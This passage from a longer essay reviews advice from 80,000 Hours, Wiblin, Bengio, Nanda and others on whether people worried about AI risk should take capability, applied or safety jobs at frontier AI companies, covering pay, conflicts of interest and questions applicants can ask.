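Pay can also affect how easily someone leaves a capabilities job. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer at a frontier company might earn about $350,000, and that safety staff there get the same rates. Some nonprofits come close, and he thought METR paid more than $300,000 for most jobs. But he put research scientists at FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, at roughly $100,000 to $170,000, so an engineer moving there could lose more than half her pay. Expert 10, who was much less worried about capabilities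 jobs, advised people in them to keep asking whether they could still leave, financially and psychologically. High pay can also make leaving easier for someone who saves most of it.

Suppose two years in a capability job would make someone 25% more productive in safety research than two years in an applied job would. If she had an 80% chance of moving to safety research from the applied job, she would need more than a 64% chance (0.8 ÷ 1.25) of moving from the capability job for it to be the better training. Any harm the capability job does would raise that threshold.

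Nobody seems to have published the share of people who take a capability job to learn and later move to safety, which would settle this question. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* surveys about three years of writing on hiring in the field and includes no such count. The usual statistic is that 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety, but these people had chosen safety before they joined.

Evidence about movement in the other direction is limited. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, one of the 72 respondents was working on capabilities, though more than half of the alumni didn't reply. The full report later listed three such people, and MATS recorded that two of them worked on pretraining at Anthropic.

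## What career advisers recommend

Career advisers don't know how many people who take a capability job to build skills go on to work in safety, so their advice rests largely on judgement. 80,000 Hours has written the most about whether to take such jobs, and its advice is much stricter now than it was in 2023.

### 80,000 Hours in 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, the career adviser 80,000 Hours published a review of jobs at frontier AI companies. It guessed that slower AI progress would be better, all else equal, and that broadly advancing capabilities was probably harmful. But it expected many roles that advance capabilities, especially junior ones, to do no harm and perhaps some good. For people early in their careers, it thought skills and contacts mattered more than the work itself, because beginners have so little effect either way. It was willing to recommend some potentially harmful jobs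 but said it could easily change its mind about this.

The charity advised readers against a few kinds of job unless they felt very good about the company. The technical jobs were those that make very large models cheaper to train, through better network designs, optimisers and hardware, or less precise arithmetic. Expert 6 gave almost the same examples of bottleneck work. The charity also named jobs in marketing, commercialisation and fundraising, which it thought tend to create hype and speed up progress.

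The charity couldn't say which company to join. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to take the risk of extinction more seriously than other companies, but the people the charity consulted disagreed strongly about which was best. A reader replied that the choice of company matters a great deal to an engineer who is thinking of building skills through capability work, and asked the charity to be more opinionated, but it answered that it had no confident view.

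The 2023 review included little about applied work. The charity thought start-ups could be good places to build skills, especially if they weren't advancing dangerous capabilities. But it guessed they were a worse choice for most of its readers, because they had no teams working on the risk of extinction.

By May 2024, 80,000 Hours had become more worried because of the previous year's events, including the turmoil at OpenAI, and it began a new version. The new version came out in August and gave the general rule "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI". 80,000 Hours called the rule pretty reasonable while nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but said it wasn't always decisive.

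The rule covers far more people than the earlier list did, because the charity had come to think that most jobs at a frontier company mainly help the company succeed. For example, the payroll engineer in the table of invented people would have passed in 2023 but would fail in 2024.

80,000 Hours made an exception for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks, including technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, information security, and work on policies for releasing models safely. It thought people in these jobs could reduce the risk even if the company as a whole was increasing it. It had some doubts about governance staff, since they help shape the rules for their own employer. It also guessed that some support jobs are helpful, such as operations work that helps a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company.

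The other exception is for companies whose leaders and structure the applicant trusts. The charity guessed that protecting powerful systems does good at any company, but that the value of communications work depends heavily on how responsible the company is. As a guide, it recommended AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies' safety practices. At the time, Anthropic ranked first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind.

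The charity had also become more favourable to applied work. Its top alternatives to frontier companies now included companies that build AI products, and perhaps do some AI research, without bringing transformative AI closer. It pointed out that people can learn machine learning there and that some of the products, such as medical ones, are socially useful. But it didn't explain how to tell which companies don't bring transformative AI closer, which is what a worried applicant wants to know. Cursor, for example, would probably have seemed to be one of them in 2024.

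The charity was wary of the argument for taking a harmful job to learn skills for a better one, because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It told readers to try hard to get the skills elsewhere first, but thought it too dogmatic to rule such jobs out completely.

Some readers wanted a firmer answer. Yonatan Cale, who had started the forum thread about particular employers, responded by quoting Mowshowitz. Earlier that year, Mowshowitz had told the charity that its guidelines were very wrong. He did not object to someone taking a safety job at a company after checking that its safety work was genuine. But he called it "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger to directly build the most capable models to gain career capital or influence.

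Another reader, Pivocajs, feared that people would take the charity's "it's complicated" to mean that anyone smart and moral could safely join. Pivocajs suggested telling people to err on the side of not joining, or saying that the charity wouldn't recommend it for 95% of those who could get a job there. A blunter warning would probably help. The charity says good candidates are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, but few applicants will think of themselves as easily swayed.

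Since then the charity has made only small changes to the review, such as updating the names of organisations, and it still ranks post-training below scale, data and algorithms. Its priorities have changed more. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argues that there is limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms are settled. The charity's latest career advice is in its podcast and newsletter.

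### The dispute over the job board

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, where its staff apply general advice to particular vacancies. Remmelt Ellen, who wrote *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, objected to several listings at frontier companies, including engineering and product jobs. The staff removed the "Human Data Team" listing and defended the rest. Hilton argued that even the non-safety jobs could suit some readers.

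Ellen opposes the safety jobs too, so no list the charity would accept could satisfy him. His complaint about the product jobs is harder to dismiss, because the 2024 review advises most readers to avoid product work at frontier companies, so a listing for such a job needs some special justification. Hilton's reason applies to some readers, but someone scanning a charity's job board may assume that every job on it does good.

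The disputed jobs may be a small part of the job board. In Zurek's later count, information security and research were the most common skills in AI companies' listings, and many of those jobs would fall under the charity's exceptions. But a job can easily stop fitting those exceptions, as the removed listing shows.

### 80,000 Hours in autumn 2026

The charity's recent advice is much more urgent. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF, expects much faster progress in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. He thinks the world should probably slow down now.

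On 22 October, 80,000 Hours (2026) published an appeal by Rob Wiblin to staff at AI companies. He said they should move immediately unless their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, or to make it less dangerous. Many technical staff, including the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, believed companies could hand all their AI research over to AI as early as 2027, and otherwise in 2028 or 2029.

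Wiblin listed eight ways in which the situation had changed, all of them debatable, he said. Two bear directly on job choice. He thought that helping with capability advances looked worse than before, especially if they brought recursive self-improvement forward, and that purely commercial work needed less and less help.

The usual argument for commercial work is that a careful company needs revenue to stay at the frontier. That argument is weaker for Anthropic now that it has so much money in reserve.

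Wiblin also expected more of safety staff. A researcher who trains a model out of one kind of bad behaviour after another would meet the 2024 rule, but Wiblin thought it unproductive to patch the symptoms of deep problems without solving them. He wanted more credible safety tests and a big effort to preserve companies' ability to monitor their models' written reasoning. He saw new opportunities in work to slow frontier AI development and in organisations outside the companies.

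On 3 November Wiblin asked staff to object loudly when their employers do wrong, and sometimes to quit and speak in public. His main example was a draft law that Anthropic had been promoting privately. The draft would let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to oppose the draft.

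Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft. This is some evidence that pressure from inside the company works, though people outside it had also criticized the draft. Wiblin thought the promised changes would still leave the states unable to halt training.

In 2024 the charity had told readers that the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. That advice was for applicants, while Wiblin was addressing current employees, so the two positions are compatible. But employees who speak up can risk their jobs. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers for reasons that Wiblin considered very weak, and then said there had been a bigger breach of trust, without describing it.

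Even a successful complaint can be hard on the person who makes it. In a comment on the 2024 review, yanni kyriacos recalled reporting a bullying manager at News Corporation at age 23. The company fired the manager, but kyriacos called making the complaint the hardest thing they had ever done and quit right afterwards.

### Advice to people not yet working on AI risk

On 30 November Rodriguez addressed people in other fields. When people used to ask her whether they should switch to AI safety, she would say something like "maybe", because many were already saving lives or reducing the suffering of animals. Now she tells them to switch if they can. She passed on a list from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, who thinks most people should do one of three things:

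- influence AI companies, as employees or as outside advocates
- influence policy that can change very quickly
- do safety research that can pay off soon

Zabel argues for hurrying with a short calculation. If the world has one year left to act and a person needs three months to change careers, nine useful months remain, and waiting one month loses about 11% of them. With five years left, 57 useful months would remain and the same delay would lose less than 2%.

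Whether an applied job makes sense as training also depends on how much time someone expects to have. Two years at an AI product company would be too long for someone who expects one year, even if the job does no harm, but could be a good investment for someone who expects ten. The charity's own pages differ on the timing. Rodriguez believes there might be only a year. 80,000 Hours also carries an article on AGI by 2030 whose author thinks the heads of the leading companies are too optimistic and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

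Rodriguez warned that the switch is hard. Her colleagues see many of the people they advise drop out once they realise how much work it takes, and some of those who persist will apply for jobs and hear nothing back. 80,000 Hours suggests that people without technical skills look first for a version of their present job in AI safety. For example, an event planner could organise conferences for researchers, and a journalist could explain the risks to the public.

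In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) acknowledged that most people can't switch. He thought the public as a whole could probably have more effect than the AI companies, because politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. An engineer who keeps an applied job can still help put pressure on politicians. Wiblin also wrote that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence, which roughly fits Mowshowitz's older guess about how many people directly advance the frontier.

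### Advice to refuse or leave

Rogero tells anyone considering a job at a frontier AI company a flat "No". Applicants who follow this advice don't have to judge the team, the project or the company's leaders. Applied ML engineers can still take most jobs elsewhere.

Bengio made his appeal in October 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton resigned in September. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) quotes his announcement that neither company was acting responsibly. Bengio repeated Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

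Bengio's appeal was less severe than its title suggests. He said he wasn't judging people who stayed, and acknowledged that they had real reasons to, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the effort. He himself had played down warnings about AI for years because he loved his research, and he called this motivated reasoning.

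He rejected the argument that one country or company must reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals, because he thought none of them was ready to do so safely. He offered LawZero as an alternative and reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

Bengio and 80,000 Hours disagree most about safety staff. The charity's exception assumes safety staff can reduce the risk from inside, while Bengio thinks safety work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model partly supports each view. The company paused its biggest training project after finding the model was alarmingly good at hacking, so the people who test models can apparently cause a delay. But it later released Astra even though, as 80,000 Hours puts it, tests couldn't prove the model was safe.

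### Advisers who favour joining

Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, argued in the discussion of the 2024 review that people should ask how much safety work advances capabilities relative to safety, rather than whether it advances capabilities. An honest model is safer, for example, but it's also more useful and so more profitable. He struggled to think of any useful safety work that didn't advance capabilities at all.

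Cale proposed keeping the results private, especially from frontier companies. Nanda replied that safety work matters only if those companies use it, and that researchers learn a lot from seeing it used in real products. He thought it very unlikely that a group could work in secret and then reveal its plan at the last minute.

This is a good defence of safety jobs at these companies, but it gives little support for working on pretraining. Nanda's question also requires estimating both effects. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes measurements that could help with that for some methods, but few applicants will have any data about a project before they join it.

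Another commenter, JackM, went further. He thought that a safety-conscious person in a job that speeds up progress might cooperate better with the safety teams, or raise concerns that another candidate would have ignored. If these effects outweighed the acceleration, he thought it could be worth encouraging people to take such jobs, especially at less reliable companies. The charity, by contrast, makes its exception for trusted companies. JackM's approach requires more courage from employees, because less reliable companies may be less willing to hear their concerns.

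In *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, wrote that it was debatable whether to take a non-safety job at an AI company. He thought it reasonable to believe that such jobs do more harm than good. But he also saw an argument for helping a careful company succeed, and thought that valued employees who speak up could influence its leaders.

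Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he left that funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, for a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. His job probably fits the charity's exception for work that reduces risk, so his example has limited relevance to ordinary capability research.

A reader called leillustrations suggested that people who do join give to AI safety at least the difference between their pay and what a safety job elsewhere would pay. This would prevent them from telling themselves they were there to do good when they were there for the money. At the salaries Kidd mentioned, an engineer earning $350,000 who might have earned $170,000 at a nonprofit would give $180,000 a year before tax. Few people would do that, which is partly why it is a useful test of motives. Donating doesn't make the capability work less harmful.

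### Where the advisers agree

| Adviser | Date | What to avoid | Applied work | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | June 2023 | Making large training runs more efficient; marketing, commercialisation and fundraising | Start-ups can teach skills but are a worse choice for most readers | Acceptable at a company that the applicant feels very good about |
| Mowshowitz | 2024 | Directly advancing the frontier | Many places offer experience with AI without advancing the frontier | Genuine safety work at a frontier company is acceptable |
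| 80,000 Hours | August 2024 | Work with acceleration as a primary effect | AI product companies are among the top alternatives | Exceptions for safety, governance and security jobs, and for trusted companies |
| Rogero | 2025 | Frontier AI companies | Ordinary useful work is generally good | Applies while there is no ironclad method of alignment |
| Bengio | October 2026 | Frontier AI companies | Recommends nonprofit work on safe AI instead | Addressed to people who put safety first |
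| Wiblin | October 2026 | Capability advances and purely commercial work at AI companies | Suggests considering new opportunities outside the companies | Stay if the job delays recursive self-improvement or makes it safer |
| Rodriguez | November 2026 | Putting off a move to AI safety | Asks people in other jobs to switch | For people who could do safety work |

All the advisers in the table would now advise a worried person against most jobs that make the best models more capable. JackM and a few of the experts in the 2023 survey are more permissive. The advisers who discuss ordinary applied work outside the frontier companies accept it. The main disagreement among advisers is about safety jobs inside those companies. 80,000 Hours, Mowshowitz and Nanda support these jobs, while Ellen and Bengio want people to leave or refuse them.

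None of these sources gives detailed criteria for choosing an applied job. The charity's 2023 list comes closest, because an applicant can check whether a job involves network designs, optimisers, reduced precision or hardware for very large models. The list would cover the GPU programmer but not someone who writes reinforcement learning tasks at a data company. People in Cale's thread tried to assess employers one by one but often lacked the facts to do it. Someone comparing Depop with Fireworks therefore has to work out the difference largely alone.

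### Money and personal ties

Many of these advisers have a stake in the answer. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The charity discloses this in a footnote to the 2024 review, where it links to his article on how AI companies can reduce risks. It also thanks Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind for feedback. Rodriguez told her listeners that Coefficient Giving funds both the charity and some of the groups she recommended.

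Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nanda and Karnofsky defended a choice that both have made, though Karnofsky wrote his article before he joined Anthropic. Bengio was recruiting for LawZero, and Rogero published his essay with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes the broader complaint that the movement has grown too close to AI companies, and argues that other people should lead the effort to stop them.

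The charity's recent advice doesn't look lenient towards Anthropic, though its ties to the company give it a motive to be. In his November episode, Wiblin criticised Anthropic first and at length, and in his October appeal he told the company's staff that capability and commercial work looked worse than before. The ties may have a subtler effect, because people whose friends and former colleagues run a company may find it easier to believe that a frontier company can be trustworthy. The second exception in the 2024 review depends on that belief.

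### Questions for applicants

80,000 Hours advises applicants to ask employers whether the job on a particular team is aimed directly at reducing a catastrophic risk, and whether it would still do good if the company turned out to be irresponsible. Managers will gladly explain the benefits of the work, and most will be sincere, but the company has selected people who believe in its decisions. Cale advises asking about the specific project, because a group called a safety team may do work that mostly advances capabilities.

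The main question about a job's output is whether speeding up AI progress would be a primary effect. Nanda would also ask how much the work helps capabilities compared with safety. Both questions are worth asking again whenever the role changes.

The 2023 review from 80,000 Hours suggests asking how the company will disclose the work, whether publishing it would create harmful hype, and who should have access to any model the person builds. These questions suit applied jobs too, and the start-up that employs the GPU programmer could answer all of them in one conversation.

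The last questions are about how easily an applicant could leave the job. The same review recommends savings that would cover 6 to 12 months without pay. An applicant should also ask when shares become theirs, because companies often reward people for staying through the first few years. Some later employers, such as governments and independent evaluators, may be reluctant to hire someone who still holds those shares.

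Applicants should also check the contract for limits on speech. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing staff promise not to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. According to 80,000 Hours, it emerged in the autumn of 2026 that Google DeepMind was having staff sign contracts that barred them for life from criticising anything Google does. Someone who signs such a contract can still resign, but can't do what Coxon did and explain in public what is wrong with the company.
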